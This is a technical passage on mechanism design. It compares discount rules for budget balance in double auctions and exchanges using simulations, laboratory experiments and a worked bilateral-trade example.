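The four positions begin to diverge over the factual question of how much people misreport their values when an organiser rescales their payments. If they misreport only slightly, the market balances its budget and still achieves almost all of the possible gain, but if they misreport heavily, the organiser would lose less by cancelling a trade or leaving some money undistributed. Researchers can't observe what real traders would truly pay, so most of the evidence comes from simulated traders and from laboratory subjects whose values the experimenter assigns.

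### Simulated exchanges

Parkes and colleagues tested their discount rules on randomly generated exchanges with 5 to 20 traders, 50 items and 100 bundles. All traders in a market shaded by the same percentage, with buyers lowering every bid and sellers raising every ask. For each percentage, they calculated how much a trader gained on average by shading along with the others instead of reporting honestly. They treated the percentage with the largest gain as the equilibrium.

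Krych (2003) pointed out in *Calculation and Analysis of Nash Equilibria of Vickrey-Based Payment Rules* that this method can pick the wrong percentage. Suppose each trader gains 20 when everyone shades by 20 percent, and 10 when everyone shades by 40 percent. The method selects 20 percent. But a trader who shades by 40 percent while the others stay at 20 percent might gain 30, and then nobody would want to stay at 20 percent. Krych therefore searched for a percentage that is each trader's best choice when all the others use it, in exchanges with five buyers, five sellers and 20 goods.

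| Rule | Shading, Parkes and colleagues | Share of possible gain | Shading, Krych | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 18% | 88% | −9.8% | 99.2% |
| Threshold | 22% | 86% | 23.4% | 95.3% |
| Fractional | 32% | 78% | 29.4% | 91.5% |
| Reverse | 44% | 64% | 43.6% | 81.1% |
| Equal | 46% | 62% | 46.5% | 78.0% |
| Small | 48% | 58% | 46.0% | 78.4% |
| No discounts | 48% | 58% | 54.5% | 69.7% |

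The two studies used different markets, which may be why similar shading destroyed much less value in Krych's. The top three rules were the same in both studies, and in the same order. Fractional, which scales every Vickrey discount by the same factor, came third.

The negative figure for Large means that buyers bid about 10 percent more than their values and sellers ask less than their costs. Because Large pays the largest Vickrey discounts first, a winning buyer who just misses a discount can raise their bid, which raises their Vickrey discount by the same amount and may make it large enough to be paid. If it is, they pay only their critical value; otherwise, they pay their inflated bid. Krych shows that at least one trader must lose money this way, unless the VCG payments for the same reports would have balanced. Large captures nearly all of the gain in these markets, but traders risk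 losing money by taking part.

### A different ranking

Lubin and Parkes repeated the exercise in *Quantifying the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms via Metrics on Payoff Distributions* (2009) with three other kinds of randomly generated exchange. They also searched for percentages that are best responses to each other, in one version with the same percentage for all traders and in another with separate percentages for traders with low, medium and high values. The table gives the range of results across the three kinds of exchange.

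| Rule | Shading, one percentage | Share of possible gain | Average shading, three percentages | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1–0.3% | 99.99–100% | 0–0.2% | 99.99–100% |
| Large | 2.3–9.8% | 98.3–99.99% | 2.8–67.1% | 78.8–99.98% |
| Threshold | 10.7–28.7% | 97.4–99.1% | 11.2–27.2% | 81.1–93.6% |
| Fractional | 53.0–71.2% | 49.1–67.3% | 62.0–81.9% | 37.1–63.1% |
| No discounts | 53.2–76.0% | 48.2–59.0% | 62.3–80.9% | 34.2–50.1% |

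The Small rule moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top, and traders shaded their bids very little under it. The Fractional rule did little better than making all traders pay their own bids.

Under Threshold, traders shaded by about the same amount in both versions, but the loss grew from at most 3 percent to between 6 and 19 percent. The loss probably grew because a buyer with a lower value can outbid one with a higher value if some buyers shade more than others. A common percentage preserves the order of the bids, so the trades that still happen tend to be the right ones.

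The results for Large also depend on whether simulated traders with different values must all shade by the same percentage. In one kind of exchange, average shading rose from 9.8 to 67.1 percent when they could choose different percentages. Lubin and Parkes explain that high-value traders expect to get their full discount without shading, so they keep the percentage low when all traders must use the same one. Low-value traders expect no discount and shade heavily once they can choose their own percentage.

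### Why the smallest maximum regret did not win

Threshold minimizes the largest regret in the market. That regret averaged about 10 percent of the surplus in these exchanges, compared with 35 percent under Small. But traders who don't know everyone else's reports have to weigh the gain from a successful lie against the loss if the lie prevents the trade.

Suppose ten traders create a surplus of 16. Eight have a Vickrey discount of 1 and two have a discount of 10, so the discounts total 28. The total regret is therefore 12 under both Threshold and Small.

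| Rule | The eight traders with a Vickrey discount of 1 | The two traders with a Vickrey discount of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Receive 0, regret 1 each | Receive 8, regret 2 each |
| Small | Receive 1, no regret | Receive 8 and 0, regrets 2 and 10 |

Under Threshold nobody's regret exceeds 2, but all ten traders could gain by lying. Eight of them only break even when they are honest, because the buyers pay what the goods are worth to them and the sellers receive their costs. These eight therefore lose nothing if a lie makes them miss the trade. Under Small they have no reason to lie, and they would lose their discount if a lie made them miss the trade.

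Lubin and Parkes found the same pattern in their simulations. Most traders had small Vickrey discounts, which Small could pay in full, and traders lost less from a failed lie under Threshold than under Small. Even a trader with a large Vickrey discount had little reason to shade heavily under Small. In the case they plotted, a small lie raised the trader's profit, and larger lies left it at the same level.

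Fractional has a different weakness on a measure from Lubin and Parkes's 2012 survey, the rate at which a person's gain rises as their report first moves away from the truth. This rate matters if people adjust their reports in small steps. In the order book with four buyers and four sellers, the buyer with value 20 saves nothing by bidding 19 under Threshold but saves about 13 cents under Fractional. A trader who experiments with slightly lower bids under Fractional therefore soon finds that they save money.

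### Comparing the distribution of gains

An organiser would like to predict shading without simulating every rule. For this purpose, the 2009 paper compares how traders' gains are distributed under a rule and under VCG, when everyone is honest. Let π be a trader's gain as a share of the surplus. If H\*(π) describes how common each gain is under VCG, and H(π) how common it is under the rule, the distance between them is

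∫ H\*(π) log(H\*(π) / H(π)) dπ

This is the Kullback-Leibler distance, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It does not depend on which trader receives which gain. In the example with ten traders, Small gives eight of them the same gain as VCG, while Threshold does so for none.

Lubin and Parkes tested the measure on 54 combinations of rule, market and type of equilibrium. A greater distance was associated with more shading (correlation 0.38) and lower efficiency (−0.38). The largest regret had a correlation of −0.11 with shading and 0.02 with efficiency, neither statistically significant.

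A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about a seventh of the variation, and distance from VCG sometimes predicts shading very poorly. Fractional and a hybrid rule called Two Triangle, which divides half the surplus by Threshold and half by Small, are almost the same distance from VCG, at about 0.074. When all traders shaded by the same percentage, they shaded by less than 1 percent under Two Triangle and by more than 50 percent under Fractional. Threshold is much closer to VCG than Two Triangle is, at 0.047, but leads to far more shading.

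The measure can also mislead an organiser who sees only shaded reports. Lubin and Parkes simulated an organiser who, after every 100 markets, switched to the rule with the best score. The organiser usually reached a good rule quickly, but in one case switched from the Small rule to the Large rule and never switched back.

### What the simulated traders could not do

In all three studies, a trader has to adjust its bids on every bundle by the same percentage. Real traders could shade the bid they expect to win with and omit their other bids, which is often the most profitable lie. Lubin and Parkes also did not allow negative percentages, so their search could not have found the overbidding that Krych found under Large. Their equilibria are stable only against the lies they allowed, and a search of this kind may find only one of several equilibria.

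The change in method does not explain why Small did so much better in 2009, because Krych had already corrected the earlier method and still found shading of 46 percent under Small. The markets also differed, and Lubin and Parkes do not say what caused the better result.

Threshold is the most predictable of these rules. When all participants shade by the same percentage, its shading is between about 11 and 29 percent in all three studies. The figures for Fractional range from 29 to 71 percent, and those for Small from almost nothing to 48 percent. An organiser who doesn't know which simulated market resembles their own may therefore prefer Threshold, even though Small has the best single result.

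These simulations also cannot test the argument that real people will fall short of equilibrium, because the simulated traders always move to the most profitable percentage.

### Large markets

When everyone trades at the same price, misreporting shrinks quickly as the market grows. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, studied a double auction with m buyers and m sellers, in which the price balances reported supply and demand. In any equilibrium, traders misreport by at most a constant divided by m, and the inefficiency is at most a constant divided by m². Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The rate of convergence to efficiency in the buyer's bid double auction*, had earlier found the same limit on misreporting for a related auction.

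A rough calculation shows where these rates come from. Suppose the price is the midpoint of the market-clearing prices, and neighbouring reports near the price are typically g cents apart. A buyer who is already bidding s cents below their true value considers lowering the bid by another cent. This lowers the price by half a cent if the bid helps to set it, which happens when the critical value is within g cents below the bid. But the buyer loses a trade worth about s cents if the critical value lies in the cent just below the bid. The first event is about g times as likely as the second, so the expected gain equals the expected loss when s is about g/2.

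With m traders on each side, g is proportional to 1/m, and so is the shading. Only trades worth at most about 1/m are lost. There are only a few of these however large the market is, so the total loss is also about 1/m. The total gain from trade grows in proportion to m, so the lost share is about 1/m².

The working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* gives slower rates for two alternatives, 1/m for a mechanism with two prices and 1/√m for a fixed price. McAfee's rule also uses two prices when it cancels a trade, but its loss can shrink faster than 1/m. In Yoon's comparison, the loss fell from 0.08 to 0.02 percent when the number of traders on each side doubled from 50 to 100. In markets of that size, whether a mechanism cancels a trade or accepts some shading hardly affects efficiency.

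The results for the double auction also apply to Threshold when everyone trades one unit of the same good, because the two mechanisms are then identical. The VCG deficit per trade is the gap between the highest and lowest market-clearing prices, so Threshold reduces each trader's Vickrey discount by half that gap. Everyone who trades has a Vickrey discount at least as large as the gap, so every discount is large enough to be reduced by the full amount. Buyers pay half the gap more than under VCG and sellers receive half the gap less, so they all trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

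Fractional has no common price, so these results do not cover it. If traders are honest and their values lie close together, its factor approaches 1 as the market grows, and traders gain little by lying. With a factor of 0.99, a buyer with value 20 who is sure that the price will be below 12 saves only 8 cents by bidding 12. But the buyer may still tell a large lie, because prices in a large market are easier to predict and the risk is therefore small too. If many traders report values close to the expected price, the reported surplus shrinks and the factor can fall as low as one half, which makes shading much more profitable.

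Adding traders also does not reduce the incentive to misreport if each trader still has few rivals. A thousand copies of the four-trader exchange, each with its own two items, would form a market of 4,000 people. Every seller would still be the only source of an item and would still have a regret of 18 under Threshold. Scaled-down matching funds have a similar problem, because adding contributors does not increase the fraction of the match that the sponsor can afford.

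Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose a general test for large groups. A mechanism passes if honesty becomes each person's best choice as the group grows. This must hold for any probability distribution from which the others' reports are independently drawn, provided every possible report has some chance of occurring. The test is weaker than truthfulness in dominant strategies but stronger than truthfulness in expectation, which requires honesty to be best only under one set of beliefs. In effect, a mechanism fails if people who cannot influence prices would still want to lie.

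Double auctions and auctions of many units in which all winners pay the same price pass, but auctions in which winners pay their own bids fail. By the same reasoning, an auction that charges half the second price fails, as does an exchange that pays a fixed fraction of each Vickrey discount.

According to Azevedo and Budish, the mechanisms for which researchers have documented harmful misreporting in practice all fail this test, including pay-as-bid auctions, a widely studied method of assigning school places, and auctions in which students bid points for university courses. This suggests that the test separates serious temptations to misreport from minor ones, although people may also misreport in mechanisms where no one has documented it. In 2013 the Wharton business school adopted a course-assignment mechanism that passes the test but is not strategyproof. Wharton tells students that each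 of them is one of 1,600 and cannot influence the prices. Administrators had worried that the old system was easy to manipulate, but did not mind that the new one is not fully truthful.

### Bargaining and contributions in the laboratory

Krych notes that with one buyer and one seller, the Threshold, Fractional, Reverse and Equal rules all split the surplus equally. An experiment on bargaining at the midpoint price therefore tests all four rules in the smallest market.

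Radner and Schotter report eight such experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*. Subjects knew their own value or cost but not the other person's. On the whole, they captured a large part of the possible gain, and their offers broadly followed the equilibrium in which offers rise in a straight line with values. That equilibrium yields 84 percent of the possible gain when values and costs are uniform over the same range.

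Trade did not collapse, which is encouraging for rescaling. But the case against the revelation principle depends on people shading less than they would in equilibrium, and these subjects behaved roughly as the equilibrium predicts. Traders in a real exchange for bundles would know less about each other and face a harder calculation, so they may not come as close to equilibrium.

People who contribute to a shared project also face a mechanism that is not truthful. In the simplest version, everyone names a contribution, and the group builds the project if the contributions cover its cost. Marks and Croson tested this version in 1999, and *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) summarises the results.

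| | Subjects know each other's values | Subjects know only their own |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient decisions | 48% | 54% |
| Efficient equilibrium strategies | 4% | 6% |

Total contributions moved towards the equilibrium level over time, although very few subjects played the efficient equilibrium strategies. Knowing the others' values did not help groups reach the right decision.

In one experiment with a public good that the organiser could withhold from people who did not pay, returning excess contributions in proportion to what people had given led to significantly more efficient outcomes than keeping the excess. The proportional rebate also did better than a strategyproof and exactly balanced rule that charges all users the same amount and excludes those who will not pay it. Here, accepting some misreporting lost less efficiency than excluding people to prevent it.

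### Misreporting when honesty is a dominant strategy

Laboratory subjects also misreport in truthful mechanisms. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, tested VCG payments for a yes-or-no decision on a public project, using groups of five or ten subjects who knew only their own values. According to Homma and colleagues, fewer than 10 percent of the bids were truthful. Attiyeh and colleagues found the misreporting much more costly than they had expected and could not explain why.

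People may misreport partly because they don't see why honesty is best. Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling*, gave some subjects tables of the payoffs from every choice, as well as an explanation of the rules. The share of truthful bids rose from 16 to 47 percent, but more than half were still untruthful.

Kawagoe and Mori point out that in any particular situation there are always lies that do just as well as the truth. Similarly, in the housemates' second-price auction for the car, the housemate with value 6 loses to a bid of 9 and gains nothing whether they bid 0, 6 or 8.90. Someone who tries these bids can't tell from the results which one is safest.

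In other problems, such as that of the three hosts choosing the number of guests for their party, every misreport lowers the payoff of the person who makes it. A host who misstates their ideal number by d changes the number of guests by d/3 and, under VCG, loses d²/6. The loss is 6 when d is 6, but only 0.17 when d is 1. In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Cason and colleagues compared two strategyproof mechanisms, one of which had many equilibria besides the truthful one. Subjects chose dominant strategies significantly more often in the other mechanism.

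Homma and colleagues directly compared a truthful mechanism with an untruthful one. Two people decide on a project that costs 20 and is worth 9 to the first and 13 to the second, and both know these values. If both report honestly under VCG, they build the project and each pays 10. The second person also pays a charge of 1, because the first would rather not build at that price. The first person loses 1 and the second gains 2, so the charge wastes half of the project's net value of 2. With voluntary contributions of 8 and 12, each would gain 1 and nothing would be wasted.

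The subjects saw only payoff tables, so neither mechanism was harder to understand. VCG led to the right decision more often, but voluntary contributions gave the subjects a larger share of the possible gain and more often left both no worse off. The setting suits voluntary contributions because two people who know each other's values can work out how to split the cost. Healy found VCG the most efficient of five mechanisms, including voluntary contributions, when groups of five did not know each other's values and the project could vary in size.

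These experiments weaken the case for strict truthfulness, since an organiser may cancel trades or burn money to make honesty a dominant strategy and still receive false reports. They also weaken the case for low regret, because if many people misreport when they have nothing to gain, keeping the possible gain below a dollar will not guarantee honest reports. Much of the misreporting seems to come from confusion, so it may not resemble the calculated shading in the simulations. The payoff tables suggest that a truthful mechanism has an advantage here, because the organiser can reduce confusion by showing people why honesty is best, whereas clearer information about a rescaled rule may teach them how to shade.

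Data from real markets can show how strong the incentive to lie is. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) describes a measure of this incentive that an analyst can calculate by simulating auctions, and applies it to data from a major ad exchange and a major search engine. The measure describes the auction's incentives but does not reveal the bidders' true values.

Settling the question would take an experiment in which people with assigned values trade under the discount rules themselves. Some groups would trade single units under Threshold, Fractional or McAfee's rule. Others would trade bundles under Threshold, Small, Fractional or VCG, with the experimenter covering the VCG deficit. Every rule would face the same sets of values over many rounds. Half of the groups would see only their own results, while the others would see all past bids and have software to calculate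 profitable misreports. For single units, the main comparison would be between the traders' own gains under Threshold and under McAfee's rule in the last rounds, when the informed groups have had time to learn how to shade their bids.

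## The four compromises compared in one market

The cost of misreporting matters only relative to the cost of preventing it, and a market with one buyer and one seller is simple enough that we can calculate both. Suppose the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and both traders know these distributions. The gap v − c is positive half the time and averages 1/3 when it is positive, so efficient trade creates an expected gain of 1/6.

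### Paying for efficient trade

VCG carries out every worthwhile trade, but runs a deficit that averages 1/6 and reaches 1 when v is 1 and c is 0.

Le and colleagues cap the deficit at 1/4 without changing its average. They start from a price of 1/2, at which supply would equal demand in a very large market with the same distributions. The buyer pays the VCG payment plus the profit the seller could have made at that price, minus 1/8, the average of that profit. The seller receives the VCG payment minus what the buyer could have gained at that price, plus 1/8. Honesty remains a dominant strategy because each trader's adjustment depends only on the other's report. In the worst case for VCG, the buyer now pays 3/8 instead of 0 and the seller receives 5/8 instead of 1.

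No efficient mechanism with dominant strategies and voluntary participation can have a lower cap on its deficit. The gain from trade averages 1/4 over the cases in which v and c add up to 1. Each adjustment depends on only one report, which is still uniformly distributed in these cases, so the adjustment has the same average as over all cases. Voluntary participation prevents that average from being positive. The deficit therefore averages at least 1/4 over these cases, so it must be at least 1/4 in one of them.

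The cap shifts some risk to the traders. Taking part is worthwhile for them only on average, because they may have to pay even if they don't trade. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.05 who meets a seller with a cost of 0.1 pays 0.275 and gets nothing.

### Posting a price

An organiser without a subsidy can post a price p, which both traders accept with probability p(1 − p). When they trade, the buyer's value averages (1 + p)/2 and the seller's cost averages p/2, so the average gain is 1/2 at any price. The expected gain is therefore p(1 − p)/2, which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/8, or 75 percent of the possible gain. Worthwhile trades are lost when the buyer's value and the seller's cost are on the same side of the price, as when the cost is 0.6 and the value is 0.9.

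Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) show in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that posted prices are essentially the only balanced and voluntary mechanisms that give both traders a dominant strategy. This is mainly because traders in a truthful mechanism cannot affect their own price. With a balanced budget, both trade at the same price, so neither trader's report can affect it.

The word "essentially" reflects some technical conditions. According to Liu and colleagues, the proof applies to trading rules that are deterministic, smooth or built from blocks, and it allows the organiser to draw the price at random. A random price cannot produce a larger expected gain here than a fixed price of 1/2, because its expected gain is an average of p(1 − p)/2 over the possible prices. However, *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) describes a mechanism that creates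 a larger expected gain than any posted price if the organiser may keep a surplus.

### Splitting the difference

The midpoint rule balances the budget but leads both traders to shade their offers. Chatterjee and Samuelson analyse the rule in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* and find an equilibrium in which offers rise linearly with values.

To derive the equilibrium, suppose a seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + 1/4. The asks are then spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. A buyer who raises a bid of b by a cent has a slightly higher chance of trading, and earns v − b on each additional trade. The extra cent also raises the price by half a cent whenever the ask is below b, which happens with a probability proportional to b − 1/4. The two effects cancel when

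v − b = (b − 1/4)/2

so the best bid is b = 2v/3 + 1/12. If buyers bid this way, the same reasoning shows that sellers should ask 2c/3 + 1/4.

The bid reaches the ask only if v − c is at least 1/4. This happens with probability 9/32, and v − c then averages 1/2. The expected gain is therefore 9/64, or 84 percent of the possible gain.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof that no balanced and voluntary mechanism can do better here again uses the fact that a buyer's expected gain rises with v at a rate equal to the buyer's chance of trading. Letting a buyer with value v trade therefore also raises the expected gain of every buyer with a higher value, a share 1 − v of all buyers. Similarly, letting a seller with cost c trade raises the expected gain of every seller with a lower cost, a share c of all sellers. On average, each trade must provide 1 − v for buyers and c for sellers, but it creates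 only v − c. Without a subsidy, v − c must therefore average at least 1/2 over all trades.

Under efficient trade, the gap between the buyer's and seller's values averages only 1/3. Dropping the trades with the smallest gaps raises this average with the least loss of gains from trade. If the traders skip every trade with a gap below g, the remaining gaps average g + (1 − g)/3, which equals 1/2 when g is 1/4. A posted price of 1/2 also produces an average gap of 1/2, but it drops some trades with large gaps and keeps some with tiny ones, such as a seller at 0.49 and a buyer at 0.51.

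### Charging for expected effects

Expected-externality payments allow every worthwhile trade and still balance the budget. A buyer who reports v causes the seller an average cost of v²/2, and a seller who reports c gives the buyer an average benefit of (1 − c²)/2. If the traders divide the expected gain equally, the buyer pays the seller

1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

whether or not they trade. Honesty is best on average, and before learning v and c each trader expects to gain 1/12.

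As in the example of the neighbours and the lamp, once the buyer knows v, the buyer's expected gain is v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if v is below about 0.41. Once the seller knows c, the seller's expected gain is (1 − c)²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if c is above about 0.59. About 65 percent of the time, at least one of them expects a loss. For example, if v is 0.2 and c is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.225 and gets nothing.

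Changing the fixed part of the payment only moves the loss from one trader to the other. An outside backer could satisfy both traders by giving each 1/12. The backer would always pay 1/6 in total, whereas the VCG deficit varies and averages 1/6.

| Mechanism | Honest reporting | Budget | Voluntary participation | Expected gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Dominant strategy | Average deficit of 1/6 | In every case | 1/6 | 100% |
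| Posted price of 1/2 | Dominant strategy | Balanced | In every case | 1/8 | 75% |
| Expected-externality payments | Best on average | Balanced | Fails for buyers below 0.41 and sellers above 0.59 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Midpoint rule, linear equilibrium | Not best | Balanced | In every case | 9/64 | 84% |

### What the 84 percent depends on

An organiser can get the midpoint rule's nine-percentage-point advantage over the posted price without misreporting. By the revelation principle, the organiser can ask for true values, order a trade when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, and set the price at (v + c + 1/2)/3. The trades and prices are the same as under the midpoint rule, and honest reporting is each trader's best choice on average.

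If the budget has to balance only on average, honesty can even be a dominant strategy. The organiser again orders a trade when the gap is at least 1/4, but charges the buyer c + 1/4 and pays the seller v − 1/4, which are the traders' critical values. The organiser makes a profit when the gap is below 1/2 and a loss when it is above, and these cancel on average. The largest possible loss is 1/2.

These truthful versions need an organiser who knows the distributions, but the midpoint rule does not. The midpoint rule also does better if people shade less than they would in equilibrium. If they shade by half the equilibrium amount, they trade whenever the gap is at least 0.1 and capture 97 percent of the possible gain. If the seller is honest and the buyer knows it, the buyer's best bid is 2v/3. They then capture 89 percent of the possible gain, but three quarters of what they capture goes to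 the buyer.

The traders could also do much worse, because the linear equilibrium is only one of many. Suppose everyone treats 0.9 as the customary price. Buyers with values of at least 0.9 bid 0.9 and the rest bid 0, while sellers with costs of at most 0.9 ask 0.9 and the rest ask 1. No trader can profit by deviating, and together they capture 27 percent of the possible gain. If all buyers bid 0 and all sellers ask 1, nobody trades, and again no single trader can profit by changing their offer. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria for this market, whose efficiency ranges from zero to the best possible under a balanced budget. It calls this discouraging for practical use unless bargainers stick to linear strategies, as the laboratory subjects in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* roughly did.

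People may not reach any equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders who reason only a few steps about each other's behaviour. The revelation principle fails for such traders, so a truthful version of a mechanism may not produce the same outcomes as the original. If the organiser cannot observe how many steps each trader takes, only posted prices, possibly drawn at random, give them reason to report truthfully. In the uniform market, that would limit a truthful mechanism to 75 percent of the possible gains from trade.

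The percentages also depend on the uniform distributions. Under the worst distributions, the best balanced and voluntary mechanism secures only half of the possible gain, and a posted price secures almost none. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a suitable posted price secures at least half of the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

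### If people avoid only obvious lies

An organiser might try to avoid both the subsidy and the lost trades by ruling out only the lies that people are likely to notice. Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade*, examine how large a subsidy efficient and voluntary trade needs if only these lies are ruled out. They use Troyan and Morrill's definition, under which a lie is obvious if it improves either the best or the worst result a person could get.

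If traders judge each bid only by its worst result, they need no subsidy. Under the midpoint rule, for example, an honest buyer gains zero at worst, and no other bid can guarantee more. The traders would therefore bid honestly and capture the full 1/6 with a balanced budget.

If traders judge a bid by its best possible result, the midpoint rule fails to keep them truthful. A buyer with value 0.8 who bids honestly pays at least 0.4, while one who bids 0.02 might pay only 0.01. Archbold and colleagues prove that no finite subsidy can fix this if the organiser limits the seller's receipt to a fixed multiple of the buyer's payment.

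Values and costs of 0 and 1 are enough for the proof, if the buyer and seller also trade when value and cost are equal. A buyer who bids 0 gets the object free when the seller asks 0, so an honest buyer with value 1 must also be able to get it free, or they would be tempted to bid 0. If this buyer gets it free when the seller asks 1, the seller must still receive at least 1. If this buyer gets it free when the seller asks 0, then a seller who asks 0 is paid nothing by the buyer after either bid. But a seller who asks 1 can receive 1, so an honest seller with cost 0 must be able to receive 1 as well. In both cases the organiser has to pay at least 1 while collecting 0, and rescaling the buyer's payment of 0 cannot cover the difference.

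The result concerns a ratio, not an amount of money. Under VCG, no lie is profitable, whether obvious or not, and the average subsidy in the uniform market is only 1/6. But the ratio is unbounded because the buyer pays c, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### When outside money is cheap or participation compulsory

A subsidy moves money from the backer to the traders, so society loses only the cost of raising it. If each dollar of subsidy costs an extra λ dollars to raise, for instance because taxes discourage work, VCG creates a net gain of (1 − λ)/6. This is more than the midpoint rule's equilibrium gain if λ is below about 0.16, and more than the posted price's gain if λ is below 0.25.

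An organiser can also subsidise only some of the trades. Suppose the two trade when the gap is at least g, the buyer pays c + g and the seller receives v − g. Honesty is a dominant strategy, and the average deficit is

(1 − g)²(1 − 4g)/6

The best choice of g is λ/(1 + 2λ) for λ up to 0.5. Above that, a subsidy costs more than the extra trades are worth. When λ is 0.1, the best g is 1/12, and the traders capture 98 percent of the possible gain with an average subsidy of 0.093, slightly more than half of what VCG requires.

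Bei and colleagues calculate what share of the possible gain an organiser can guarantee with a given subsidy, whatever the distributions, if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average. The subsidy helps most where the market would perform worst without it.

| Average subsidy, as a share of the possible gain | Gain captured, uniform market | Gain captured, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 50% |
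| 10% | 88.6% | 73.5% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 94.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

An organiser who wants a profit has to restrict trade further. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker's expected profit is highest when g is 1/2. The expected gain from trade then falls to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of it.

If participation is compulsory, or if both traders sign up before they learn their values, expected-externality payments do best, since the traders get the full 1/6 without a subsidy. Dominant strategies are then also possible without a deficit. Le and colleagues' capped mechanism never loses more than 1/4, so a fee of 1/8 from each trader always covers the loss. But the fees exceed the loss by 1/12 on average. If the organiser keeps that money, the traders share only 1/12, less than the 1/8 they would gain from a posted price.

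Sometimes only one trader has to commit early. *Efficient Bilateral Trade under Sequential Revelation* (Liu, Lu and Shi, 2026) shows that efficient trade can balance the budget exactly if the buyer already knows v but the seller joins before learning c. In the uniform market, the buyer could pay the seller 1/6 + (v² − c²)/2. Every buyer would then expect to gain v²/2, so none would refuse, and the seller would expect to break even.
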